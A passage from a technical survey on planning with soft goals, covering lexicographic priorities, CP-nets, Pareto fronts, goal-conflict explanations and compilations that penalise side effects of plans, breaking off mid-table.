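Researchers also continue to build planners that keep soft goals explicit. *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that uses up time while it plans, so it may find a plan too late to use it. The method builds on the 2013 planner's separate estimates for different sets of soft goals. For each set, it estimates how much longer the search will take, the penalty for goals the plan will miss, and when the agent must start acting.

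In their example, the planner has time to explore only one of two options. One will certainly yield a plan with a cost of 15. The other has a 50% chance of yielding a plan with a cost of 5 and otherwise yields nothing, and having no plan costs 100. The safe option is better, with an expected cost of 15 against 52.5. But if the planner already has a plan with a cost of 20, the risky option has an expected cost of only 12.5 and is better.

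This calculation requires knowing how long each level of success would take, which the total cost of a compiled plan does not show. Coles and colleagues compared their method with an earlier planner for the same setting that kept searching after finding its first plan. On one satellite problem, the average number of missed soft goals fell from 11.6 to zero, but on another it rose from two to three.

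## Priorities, incomparable goals and unknown values

The robot's owner has so far valued an intact vase at 10 and a closed door at 3, but many people could not supply such numbers. An owner may be sure that the vase matters more than the door without knowing how much more, or may be unable to rank two outcomes. Keyder and Geffner's compilation needs a number for every soft goal, and whether suitable numbers exist depends on the kind of preference.

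### Strict priorities

Suppose the owner wants the robot to save the vase whenever it can, and to consider the door and the cost only when choosing between plans with the same outcome for the vase. This preference is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

A large enough value for the vase produces this ranking. A closed door earns 3, and the costs of plans A, B and C differ by at most 7, so a plan that breaks the vase can gain at most 3 + 7 = 10 on everything else. If the vase is worth 11, every plan that saves it has a higher net benefit than every plan that breaks it. For these three plans, any value above 5 is enough, because plan A leaves the door open. But the owner can calculate the limit of 10 from the door's value and the range of costs, without knowing which combinations of the two are possible.

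The same reasoning covers a longer list of priorities. With $m$ soft goals in order of importance and cost in last place, each goal needs a value greater than $D$, the largest difference in cost between plans, plus the values of all the less important goals. If costs are whole numbers, it is enough to double the value at each level:

$$u_m = D+1,\quad u_{m-1} = 2(D+1),\quad \ldots,\quad u_1 = 2^{m-1}(D+1).$$

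If the vase has first priority, the door second and cost third, the door gets a value of 8 and the vase 16. Plans A, B and C then have compiled costs of 28, 17 and 11. With 20 soft goals and the same range of costs, the most important goal would have a value of 4,194,304. That number has only 23 binary digits, so the compiled problem stays small.

The range of costs can be a bigger problem than the number of goals. The robot can drive back and forth any number of times, so plan costs have no upper limit. When preferences concern only the final state, a planner can ignore plans that visit a state twice, since removing the loop leads to the same final state at no greater cost. With $n$ fluents there are at most $2^n$ states, so the remaining plans have at most $2^n - 1$ actions. If no action costs more than $c_{max}$, then $(2^n - 1)\,c_{max}$ is a safe choice for $D$.

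Some problems need plans this long. Suppose the only way to achieve a soft goal is to count a 40-digit binary counter from zero to its maximum, at a cost of 1 per step. The plan costs 1,099,511,627,775, so an owner who ranks this goal above cost must give it a value greater than that. With a lower value and no other goals, the best plan is to do nothing. For 100 fluents the safe value is above $10^{30}$, too large for the 64-bit integers that most programs use. Trajectory preferences can require even longer plans. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) point out in *Specifying and computing preferred plans* that a plan may have to visit the same state several times to satisfy one, so even the shortest suitable plan may have more steps than there are states.

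The owner can avoid large numbers by running the planner in stages. The first run makes the vase a hard goal and checks whether a plan exists. If one does, the vase stays a hard goal in later runs. If not, the owner drops it. The next run does the same for the door, and the last run minimizes cost. This takes $m + 1$ runs instead of one.

Large weights can also represent hard goals. In *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, Juma, Hsu and McIlraith translate a planning problem into logical clauses, some compulsory and some optional, and use a solver that maximizes the total weight of the optional clauses it satisfies. Many such solvers require a special weight for compulsory clauses, so the translation gives each one a weight greater than that of all the optional clauses combined. This weight can be modest because the planning problems in the paper have no action costs.

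### Preferences that depend on circumstances

Some preferences apply only under a condition. *Representing and Reasoning with Preference Requirements Using Goals* (Liaskos, McIlraith and Mylopoulos, 2009) gives a hospital example in which nurses would rather not talk to patients remotely, but would do it from the nursing station if they had to. The preference for the nursing station matters only when the first choice is unavailable.

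A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, records such preferences as a graph. Each variable has a node with a table that ranks its values. An arrow from "window" to "door" means that the ranking of the door's positions depends on the window. Suppose the owner likes fresh air but dislikes both draughts and stuffy rooms:

| Variable | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| window | none | open over shut |
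| door | window open | closed over open |
| door | window shut | open over closed |

Each row compares states that differ only in that variable. Together the rows rank all four combinations, from best to worst: window open and door closed, both open, window closed and door open, and both closed.

Two soft goals reproduce this ranking. An open window is worth 2, and the formula "exactly one of the two is open" is worth 1, so the four combinations score 3, 2, 1 and 0. Keyder and Geffner's extended compilation can handle the formula because it is a disjunction of two conjunctions. However, the numbers add information the owner never gave. If opening the window costs 3, the planner will leave it shut, although the CP-net does not compare fresh air with cost.

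In *Planning with goal preferences and constraints* (2005), Brafman and Chernyavsky used an extension of CP-nets to express preferences among goals and tested their planning algorithm on configuration problems.

CP-nets often leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose the owner prefers an intact vase to a broken one and a closed door to an open one, and the CP-net has no arrow between the two variables. Compare an intact vase and an open door with a broken vase and a closed door. Moving from either outcome to the other makes one variable better and the other worse, so no series of single improvements connects them, and the CP-net ranks neither above the other.

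### When neither plan is better

Numerical utilities cannot represent two plans as incomparable. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, by Son and Pontelli, describes a trip from home to school in which walking is cheap but slow and a taxi is fast but expensive. In their language, a user who ranks cost above time gets the walk, and one who ranks time above cost gets the taxi. A user can also combine the two criteria without ranking them, so that one plan beats another only if it is better on one criterion and at least as good on the other. Neither the walk nor the taxi then beats the other.

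A walk through a park, which the user finds pleasant, takes no more time or money than the ordinary walk. It beats the ordinary walk, but it still neither beats the taxi nor loses to it. No sum of goal values can reproduce all three comparisons. If cheapness and speed are each worth 5, the ordinary walk ties with the taxi, but a park worth 1 puts the park walk ahead of the taxi by 6 to 5. If speed is worth 6 instead, the taxi ties with the park walk but beats the ordinary one. Every method that gives each plan a single score has this problem, because any plan that beats one of two equally scored plans also beats the other.

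The planner still returns a reasonable plan. If all the values are positive, no other plan can beat the one with the highest sum, because any plan that did would have a higher sum. But the user can't tell that the choice between the walk and the taxi came from arbitrary numbers. One remedy is to return several plans. *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences* uses answer set programming, the form of logic programming that Son and Pontelli also used, to find sets of preferred plans.

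Bienvenu and colleagues took the opposite course and asked for more information from the user. They argued that purely ordinal preferences leave too many outcomes incomparable, so in their language users grade each alternative on an ordered scale, here from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). In their example, Claire grades dinners by food and by convenience. Spaghetti gets 0, pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. A takeaway is the most convenient option, and cooking after a trip to the shops the least. Bienvenu and colleagues offer several ways to combine the grades:

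| Plan | Food | Convenience | Food first | Leximin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| takeaway pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 3rd | 1st | 0.4 (1st) |
| spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 1st | 2nd | 0.7 (tied 2nd) |
| crêpes cooked at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4th | 4th | 0.7 (tied 2nd) |
| shop, then cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 2nd | 3rd | 0.9 (4th) |

"Food first" is a lexicographic ranking, in which convenience only breaks ties. The leximin ranking treats food and convenience alike. It compares plans by their better grades first and uses their worse grades to break ties.

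All three rankings are complete, so a modeller can turn each of them into a sum. For "food first", multiplying the food grades by 11 is enough, because they differ by at least 0.1 and the convenience grades by at most 1. For leximin, the modeller can give each grade a reward more than twice that of the next-worse grade. The rewards for the seven grades 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 could be 729, 243, 81, 27, 9, 3 and 1. The totals are then 810 for the pizza, 738 for the restaurant, 732 for the home-cooked spaghetti and 270 for the crêpes. Claire's grades contain enough information for this, but the method does not help a user who cannot grade the alternatives.

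### Several objectives at once

Geißer, Haslum and colleagues observe in *Admissible Heuristics for Multi-Objective Planning* that practical problems commonly have objectives that are hard to weight in advance. A multi-objective planner keeps the objectives separate and looks for the Pareto front, the set of plans that no other plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

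If the robot's owner wants to avoid a broken vase, an open door and high cost, the three plans look like this:

| Plan | Vase broken | Door open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 11 |

No plan in the table dominates another, so all three are on the front. Keyder and Geffner's compilation merges the columns into one cost, and with the original values an optimal planner returns only plan C. The owner can get plan B by valuing the vase above 5 and the door below 2, or plan A by valuing the vase below 5 and the two together below 7. But trying different values does not always reveal the whole front, because when the planner combines all the soft goals into one total value, an undominated plan may not be best at any exchange rate, as with plan B in one of the budget examples.

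The accounting actions also work with several separate costs, as in Katz and colleagues' version for fixed budgets. If each forgo action adds 1 to a separate cost for its own goal, and ordinary actions add only to the original plan cost, a multi-objective planner can find the full Pareto front of the compiled problem, which again has only hard goals. The owner can then choose among the plans.

The front may be too large to read. Suppose a robot can make any of 20 detours. The first costs 1 and saves something worth 1, and both amounts double with each further detour. Each of the 1,048,576 combinations has a different value and a cost equal to that value, so none dominates another. Zhang, Salzman and colleagues note in *A\*pex* (2022) that the number of undominated paths can be exponential in the size of the graph, and they present an algorithm that approximates the front.

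Guiding the search is also harder. Geißer and colleagues write that the standard heuristics combine separate estimates for each objective. At the start of the robot's problem, even perfect separate estimates would give an intact vase, a closed door and a cost of 4, but no plan achieves all three.

### Finding the goals that conflict

A user who does not know what the goals are worth may learn more from seeing which ones exclude each other. In *A new approach to plan-space explanation* (2020), Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed answering "why does this plan not achieve A?" by listing the goals that would become impossible if it did.

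Suppose the robot has a budget of 10 and can shut the door after plan A, for a total cost of 6. It can save the vase or leave the door closed, but not both, because plan C, which does both, costs 11. If the owner asks why plan B leaves the door open, the answer is that closing it within the budget would require breaking the vase. This answer does not depend on how much the vase or the closed door is worth.

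The vase and the door form a minimal unsolvable goal subset, which means that no plan within the budget achieves every goal in the subset, but dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable together. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives a larger example with two delivery trucks, three units of fuel for each, and 11 desired properties of the plan. It has ten such subsets. One is an obvious conflict because it would require delivering the same package to two places. It is much harder to spot that keeping the red truck off a certain road rules out carrying two particular packages in the same truck.

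Their tool works in rounds. The user selects some soft goals, and an ordinary planner treats them as hard goals and looks for a plan. The user can then ask about the goals that the plan misses and change the selection. The tool also handles trajectory preferences by first compiling them into facts about the final state.

To find the conflicts, the algorithm explores the states that a plan can reach within the budget. It records which soft goals each acceptable final state satisfies, and keeps only the achievable sets that no larger achievable set contains. Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, illustrate their work with four goals, for which these maximal sets are $\{g_1,g_2\}$, $\{g_1,g_3\}$, $\{g_2,g_3\}$ and $\{g_3,g_4\}$. A selection of goals is achievable if one of the maximal sets contains it. An impossible selection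 must therefore include at least one goal from outside each maximal set. The smallest selections that do so are

$$\{g_1,g_4\},\quad \{g_2,g_4\},\quad \{g_1,g_2,g_3\}.$$

The maximal sets also show which goals the user can drop to resolve the conflicts. For example, if the user drops $g_3$ and $g_4$, a plan can achieve both remaining goals.

This calculation is about as hard as optimal planning with a budget, and it can produce a long list of conflicts. If a budget allows any ten of 20 equal tasks, every group of 11 is a minimal conflict, and there are 167,960 such groups. "You can do at most ten" would be a much better explanation than the list.

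### Whether the explanations help

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested the method in 2022 with 100 participants in each of three domains. Half of the participants could ask questions about conflicts. Each goal had a fixed number of points, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. The planner and the explanation program did not use the points, so participants had to find good combinations of goals themselves.

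| Domain | Desired properties | Minimal conflicts | Advantage from asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | significant throughout |
| package transport | 15 | 37 | significant from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | not significant |

The average score was higher with explanations in all three domains, and participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness. On the rover task, people who had already used the tool did better than newcomers. Eifler and colleagues excluded anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions, which may have favoured the explanations by removing some less engaged participants from that group only.

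The study also tested a narrower problem than the one that motivated it. Eifler and colleagues acknowledge that, because the points were fixed, a planner for soft goals could have found the best combination directly. The results show that people can use conflicts to search for a good trade-off, but not that seeing conflicts helps them decide what the goals are worth to them.

### Larger problems and ordinary language

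In their 2024 paper, Eifler, Fišer and colleagues made the calculation feasible for larger problems by searching only near the plans that a learned policy produces. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and theirs came from a neural network trained on problems from the same domain. In one version, the search covers only plans that depart from the policy at most $r$ times.

In the four-goal example, the policy alone reaches $\{g_2,g_3\}$, so with $r = 0$ the program reports that $g_1$ and $g_4$ are each impossible. With $r = 1$ it reports the conflicts $\{g_1,g_2\}$, $\{g_1,g_4\}$ and $\{g_2,g_4\}$. The conflict $\{g_1,g_2\}$ is false, because a plan with more departures achieves both goals. The method can therefore report conflicts that do not exist, but it never reports an impossible combination as achievable.

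On problems small enough for an exact answer, stopping the full search early converged faster in nine of 12 domains. The policy was more useful on larger problems. After 30 minutes, the version that counts departures had found, on average, more than twice as many achievable combinations as the interrupted full search in four domains. In some domains, many of the test problems were also training problems for the policy, which may have improved its results. The test set included a task based on unloading aircraft parts at Airbus, with realistically sized instances that are too large for the exact method.

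A list of conflicts does not explain why the goals conflict. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) addresses the related question of why a whole problem has no solution. It identifies waypoints that any plan would have to pass through to reach the goal, which gives a user specific places to look for the obstacle.

The system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* lets users ask in ordinary language why goals conflict, what they would lose by insisting on one, or how to make it achievable. In a study with 131 participants, one group used this chat interface and the other chose from fixed questions with template answers. The task had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal ways to resolve them.

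The chat group scored 20.8 out of 27 on average and the template group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chat users rated the explanations as more helpful and asked half as many questions, although the system often ran several conflict queries to answer a single question. Within the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this may be because more motivated people did both. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small model, which interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. The researchers switched off the part that turns a user's own words into new goals so that everyone would solve the same problem. The study therefore did not test whether the system can help people state goals beyond those they were given.

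## Unwanted changes written as soft goals

Every method so far starts from goals that somebody has stated. The robot protects the vase only because its owner thought to mention it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. An objective that covers one part of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. If delivering the cup is the only goal, plan A is best because it has the lowest cost, even though it breaks the vase.

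The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and listing every such side effect may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the present state of a room often reflects what people want.

Soft goals can provide such a penalty. A planning problem already lists everything that can change, which are its fluents. A compiler can add a soft goal for each fluent to keep its initial value, so nobody has to think of the vase in advance.

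### What counts as a side effect

In 2022 Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, took this step. They define a side effect informally as any change that results from a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. For a STRIPS problem with initial state $I$ and goal $G$, they make this exact. If plan $\pi$ ends in state $s_\pi$, its fluent side effects are

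$$\{f : f \in s_\pi,\ f \notin I,\ f \notin G\} \;\cup\; \{\neg f : f \in I,\ f \notin s_\pi\}.$$

The first set contains the facts that became true but are not part of the goal, and the second contains the facts that were true at the start and are now false. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same problem has fewer fluent side effects.

Klassen and colleagues suggest that one reason planning researchers had mostly overlooked the problem is that people usually write planning models by hand for one task. Such a model often has no symbol for a broken vase. More general models, perhaps learned from data, would contain many more facts that a plan could change.

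In an earlier version from 2021, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith compare this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. A description of an action has to convey what the action leaves unchanged, but nobody can list all of that. STRIPS therefore assumes by default that an action changes only the fluents in its lists. Similarly, the definition of a side effect assumes by default that the owner wants everything the goal omits to stay as it is.

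### The fluent-preserving compilation

Klassen and McIlraith's 2021 version adds a soft goal worth 1 for each fluent to end with its initial value, unless the hard goal requires it to change. Every action has cost 0, so a plan's net benefit is the number of these soft goals it satisfies, and the best plan has the fewest side effects. Keyder and Geffner's compilation can then remove the soft goals.

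The 2022 paper combines the two steps. For each fluent $f$ outside the goal, the compiler adds a fluent $noted_f$ and two actions, a check $\checkmark_f$ and a cross $\times_f$, which correspond to collect and forgo.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| each ordinary action $a$ | $Pre(a)$, and *ended* is false | same as before | 0 |
| $end$ | every fluent in $G$ | adds *ended* | 0 |
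| $\checkmark_f$ | *ended*, and $f$ has its initial value | adds $noted_f$ | 0 |
| $\times_f$ | *ended*, and $f$ has changed | adds $noted_f$ | 1 |

The compiled goal consists of *ended* and $noted_f$ for every fluent $f$ outside $G$. As with collect and forgo, only one of the two actions is available for each fluent. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues use this to prove that the lowest-cost compiled plans correspond exactly to the fluent-preserving plans.

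The definition omits Keyder and Geffner's safeguard against repeated accounting actions, so a satisficing planner might apply the same cross action twice and incur a cost of 2 for one change. A lowest-cost plan never does this, so the result still holds.

Suppose the robot's only fluents are "cup delivered", "vase intact" and "door closed". "Cup delivered" is the goal, so the compiler adds checks and crosses for the other two.

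| Plan | Vase | Door | Compiled cost | Original cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cross, 1 | cross, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | check, 0 | cross, 1 | 1 | 9 |
| C | check, 0 | check, 0 | 0 | 11 |

Plan C is best again, this time without any values from the owner. Its original cost of 11 doesn't affect the choice, because ordinary actions cost nothing in the compiled problem. Plan C would still beat plan B if shutting the door took a thousand actions, and it would rank just as high if the robot circled the hall for an hour before making the delivery.

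### Weighing changes against cost

Klassen and colleagues listed the trade-off between a plan's cost and its side effects as future work. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* addresses it by minimizing the plan's original cost plus a weight $\omega$ for each fluent that ends with a different value than it started with. This sum also includes the changes the goal requires, but every plan makes those, so they don't affect how plans are ranked.

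Not counting those required changes, the robot's plans score $4 + 2\omega$, $9 + \omega$ and 11. Plan A has the lowest score when $\omega$ is below 3.5, and plan C does when it is above. With a weight of 1, which might seem the natural choice, the robot drives through the vase. The owner does not have to value each object separately, but somebody still has to decide how much extra cost is worth accepting to avoid one change.

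Sometimes a few extra actions avoid many changes. In one satellite problem from the paper, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed eight fluents. With a weight of 1,000, the planner found a plan that changed only three, at a cost of 12. But most of the test problems left little room for improvement. Even with that weight, the compilation reduced the number of changes in only 37 percent of the problems the planner could solve in both forms.

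The compiled problems were also much harder to solve. An optimal planner solved 948 of 1,847 competition problems in their original form, but only 123 when they were compiled with a weight of 1. This may be partly because this compilation lets the planner check the fluents in any order. Klassen and colleagues used Keyder and Geffner's fixed order in their own experiments.

A simpler "eager" version in the same paper needs no accounting actions. It raises the cost of each ordinary action by $\omega$ for every fluent that the action moves away from its initial value. The planner solved 893 problems in this form with a weight of 1, nearly as many as in the original form. The eager version is less accurate, however, because it keeps the penalty even when a later action restores the initial value. Opening the door adds $\omega$, and shutting it doesn't remove that penalty. Plan B therefore scores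 $9 + \omega$ and plan C scores $11 + \omega$, so no weight makes shutting the door worthwhile. The eager version may still discourage permanent damage, such as breaking the vase.

### What the count depends on

Counting changed fluents seems neutral, but the result depends on how the modeller has described the world. Take again the budget of 10 under which the robot can save the vase or leave the door closed, but not both. The number of side effects in each case depends on which fluents the model contains:

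| Fluents in the model, apart from the goal | Door left open | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| "vase intact", "door closed" | 1 | 1 |
| the same, plus "door open" | 2 | 1 |
| the same, plus "vase on its stand" and "vase holds water" | 2 | 3 |

The two plans tie under the first list. Breaking the vase is the better choice under the second list. It is the worse choice under the third, because three fluents in that list represent the same broken vase. None of these lists is strange, and complementary pairs such as "door open" and "door closed" are common in STRIPS models.

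Movement has a similar problem. In the delivery example from *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, a truck that ends up somewhere new counts as two changes, because it is no longer at its old location and is now at a new one. The count is the same whether the truck is one street away or across the country. Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan may be constant or constantly changing, depending on the representation. A model with the fluent "fan on" would record no change, while one with fluents for the position of each blade would record several.

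A change counts only if a fluent records it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every model of a complex environment must leave something out. If the robot's model has no fluent for the vase, plan A appears to make only one change, and the planner cannot distinguish it from plan B. Klassen and McIlraith point out that a modeller who did not think to protect the vase may not have thought to represent it either. The compilation therefore helps only with things that the modeller described but did not mention in the goal.

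Even a perfect list of fluents would not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty favours a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste, such as oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because a large penalty shuts the plant down and a small one still favours the toxic reaction.

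The same objection applies to welcome changes. Lindner and colleagues add that the plant should remove carbon dioxide from the air if it could do so at no cost, but a penalty on all change would discourage this. In the fluent-preserving compilation, an unrequested improvement adds 1 to the plan's cost, as does an unrequested breakage.

Weights can correct both errors. Klassen and colleagues suggest giving some fluents, such as one for a broken vase, more weight than others, and a compiler can do this by changing the costs of the cross actions. But an owner who sets weights of 10 for the vase and 3 for the door is again stating values for individual soft goals. This is still better than starting from nothing, because every fluent without a special weight keeps its default of 1. If the owner forgets the lamp, it still has a little protection, though perhaps not enough if saving it would mean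 disturbing two unimportant things.

### Side effects that the goal requires

Some side effects are unavoidable. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues contrast breaking a vase, which an agent can avoid by walking around it, with breaking eggs, which it must do to make an omelette. A rule forbidding all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the omelette.

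Klassen and McIlraith call a side effect necessary if it occurs in every plan that achieves the goal, and discretionary otherwise. The compilation doesn't need to distinguish the two. If every omelette requires three broken eggs, the penalty for those three adds the same amount to every compiled plan's cost and doesn't change the ranking. A plan that breaks a fourth egg still ranks below one that doesn't. Making all the initial values hard goals would instead leave the problem with no solution.

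Necessary side effects are common even in simple problems. If the robot's model has a fluent "cup in hall", every delivery makes it false. The goal mentions only "cup delivered", so this change is a side effect by the definition, although it is just another description of what the owner asked for.

A planner can test whether a side effect is unavoidable by making the fluent's initial value a hard goal. If no plan exists, the effect is unavoidable. But testing fluents one at a time may not show whether a plan can avoid several side effects together. Under the budget of 10, a plan can avoid breaking the vase or leaving the door open, but not both.

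The compilation also doesn't prevent the robot from doing a task whose necessary side effects are unacceptable. The delivery is a hard goal, so if the only route led through the vase, the robot would take it regardless of the weight on keeping the vase intact. Klassen and McIlraith suggest finding such cases with landmarks, which are conditions that hold at some point in every plan and which planners already calculate for their heuristics. Any landmark that is false at the start and not part of the goal is a side effect that every plan must cause, at least temporarily. The open study door is such a side effect in the robot's task. If a landmark is dangerous, the right decision may be to give up the task.

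### The starting state as a baseline

The compilation measures change from the initial state. Amodei and colleagues called this approach "very naive" because an agent that tries to stay close to its starting state will also resist changes caused by nature or other agents.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which takes the same time whether or not it removes the dish from the belt. With no penalty for side effects, it leaves the dish alone. With a penalty based on the starting state, it removes the dish, because once the customer has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state.

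Klassen and colleagues note that this objection hardly arises in classical planning, which assumes that only the planner's own actions change anything. A definition in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows why. An extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if, once the task itself is removed, some other behaviour earns more of that reward than the default behaviour, such as doing nothing. In the restaurant, doing nothing lets the customer eat the sushi, so interfering earns more of the reward. In the robot's problem, doing nothing leaves every fluent at its initial value and so has no side effects. No plan can have fewer, so there is no incentive to interfere.

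This protection lasts only as long as the assumption holds. Suppose the owner opens a window while the robot is working, and the robot then has to replan. If the planner keeps the original initial state as its baseline, the robot will try to shut the window. If the planner uses the current state instead, the robot will leave the window open, but the planner will also treat any damage the robot has already done as part of the state to preserve.

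Many researchers use a different baseline, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. This removes the incentive to take the sushi, but it can lead to offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 tests, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent then puts the vase back, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

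In classical planning the two baselines are identical, so fluent-preserving plans can involve offsetting too. A hard goal must be true at the end, so the robot can't undo the delivery, but it may undo consequences that aren't part of the goal. Suppose the owner asks the robot to repair a broken lamp, and the repaired lamp lights up the room. If "room dark" was true at the start, the robot will switch the lamp off before it finishes. Lindner and colleagues distinguish this from useful offsetting, in which an agent restores something it changed only on the way to its goal, as when the robot shuts the study door in plan C. The compilation rewards both kinds equally.

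### Side effects during a plan

Plan C has no fluent side effects, even though the door is open for part of the time. Klassen and McIlraith describe a case where such a temporary change matters. Someone going out for groceries could save effort by leaving the front door open and shutting it only after returning. The final state would be the same as if the door had been closed throughout the trip, but anyone could have entered the house in the meantime.

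For such cases they propose adding up the deviations after every action. If a plan with $k$ actions passes through the states $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, the planner minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(s_i, s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state and $d$ measures the distance between two states, for example by counting side effects. A planner could use this sum by itself or to choose between plans that have equally few side effects at the end.

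Suppose the model records whether the door is closed and whether the shopper is at home, but leaves out the groceries because they are the goal. If the shopper leaves the door open during the trip, the plan has seven actions: open the door, go out, walk to the shop, buy food, walk back, go in and shut the door. The door is open after six actions and the shopper is out after four, so the sum is 10. Shutting the door on the way out and opening it again on the way back adds two actions. The door is then open after four actions and the shopper is out after six, so the sum is still 10.

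If each walk consists of ten short actions instead of one long one, the first plan's sum rises to 46 and the second's to only 28, although the distance to the shop is the same. The measure counts actions, so it reflects how long the door stays open only if every action takes about the same time. It also favours delaying unavoidable changes. A cook following it would break the eggs as late as the recipe allowed, since an egg broken earlier counts in more states.

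Klassen and McIlraith left computing such plans to future work. The compiled problem has to add a cost after every action, based on how many fluents differ from their initial values at that point, so marking each soft goal as met or unmet at the end of the plan is not enough.

The model also leaves out the reason for shutting the door. In a similar example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent goes to a shop and leaves the door open, and the wind knocks over a vase inside the house. A classical planning model has no wind or burglars, so in the model an open door does no harm. But it still adds to the sum of deviations, which favours plans that shut it.

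## Protecting what other agents can still do

Counting changed fluents penalizes a broken vase and a misplaced chair equally. Often a change is harmful only because it affects someone else. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that finishes its task still holding a screwdriver, which is a problem only for others who need one. In the same 2022 paper, they therefore propose a second way to recognize harmful side effects, based on what other agents could do before the plan but can no longer do after it.

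### Blocked goals and blocked plans

In this setting, several agents share an environment, each with its own actions. The acting agent carries out its whole plan, and then one agent, possibly the same one, pursues a goal of its own.

A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but cannot reach it from the plan's final state. It has a policy side effect if the agent could have reached the goal by following its current policy, but that policy no longer reaches it from the plan's final state. A blocked goal always means a blocked policy, since no policy can reach an unreachable goal. The reverse does not hold, because the agent may still be able to reach the goal by a different policy.

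To compare plans, the modeller writes a list $H$ of pairs, each consisting of a possible future goal $\hat{G}$ and an agent $i$ that might want it, and gives each pair a weight $w$. The score of plan $\pi$ is the total weight of the goals it blocks:

$$\sum_{\langle \hat{G}, i\rangle \in H} w(\hat{G}, i)\,[\,i \text{ cannot reach } \hat{G} \text{ after } \pi\,].$$

A plan is goal-preserving if no other plan has a lower score. Policy-preserving plans have the same definition, with policies in place of agents.

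Klassen and McIlraith's main example is a robot truck that has to reach a factory across a grid where a beaver and a raccoon live. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and the animals cannot enter oily cells. The beaver may want to go to a tree or to some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. It can clean up to three cells, which is enough to save two of the goals, but saving all three would take four.

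| What the truck cleans | Goals still reachable | Goals blocked | Present plans blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 3 | 3 |
| the beaver's two paths | tree, wood | 1 | 1 |
| the beaver's path to the tree and a new path for the raccoon | tree, fountain | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows tie on goals but differ on plans, because in the last row the raccoon can reach the fountain only by a path it did not intend to take. This difference matters if working out a new plan takes a lot of effort, or if the raccoon does not know about the oil and sets off on its original path.

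Several earlier methods, including those of Krakovna and colleagues, protect the acting agent's own future abilities. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf without limiting itself, even though shorter agents can no longer reach it.

### Keeping another agent's plan workable

To protect a plan, the compiler has to know which final states the plan still works from. It finds them by regression, the backward calculation that Bonassi and colleagues use for numeric conditions. If $\varphi$ is a set of fluents that must hold after action $a$, the fluents that must hold before it are

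$$R(\varphi, a) = (\varphi \setminus Add(a)) \cup Pre(a),$$

provided that $a$ deletes nothing in $\varphi$. Repeating this from the last action to the first gives the conditions for any final part of the plan.

Suppose that a visitor will arrive after the robot has delivered the cup, and plans to open the study door and walk in. Regression gives three conditions:

| Steps of the visitor's plan still to do | What must hold |
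|---|---|
| none | visitor in study |
| walk in | visitor in hall, door open |
| open the door, walk in | visitor in hall, door closed |

Klassen and McIlraith's 2021 version used only the condition for the complete plan and made it a soft goal. Plan B would then count as interfering with the visitor because it leaves the door open, and nobody can open a door that is already open. The 2022 version turns the visitor's plan into a policy that skips any steps no longer needed. The visitor can succeed if any one of the three conditions holds, so plan B now does no harm, though it still has a fluent side effect.

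With $R_k(h)$ for the condition under which the last $k$ steps of plan $h$ work, the compiled problem has these actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
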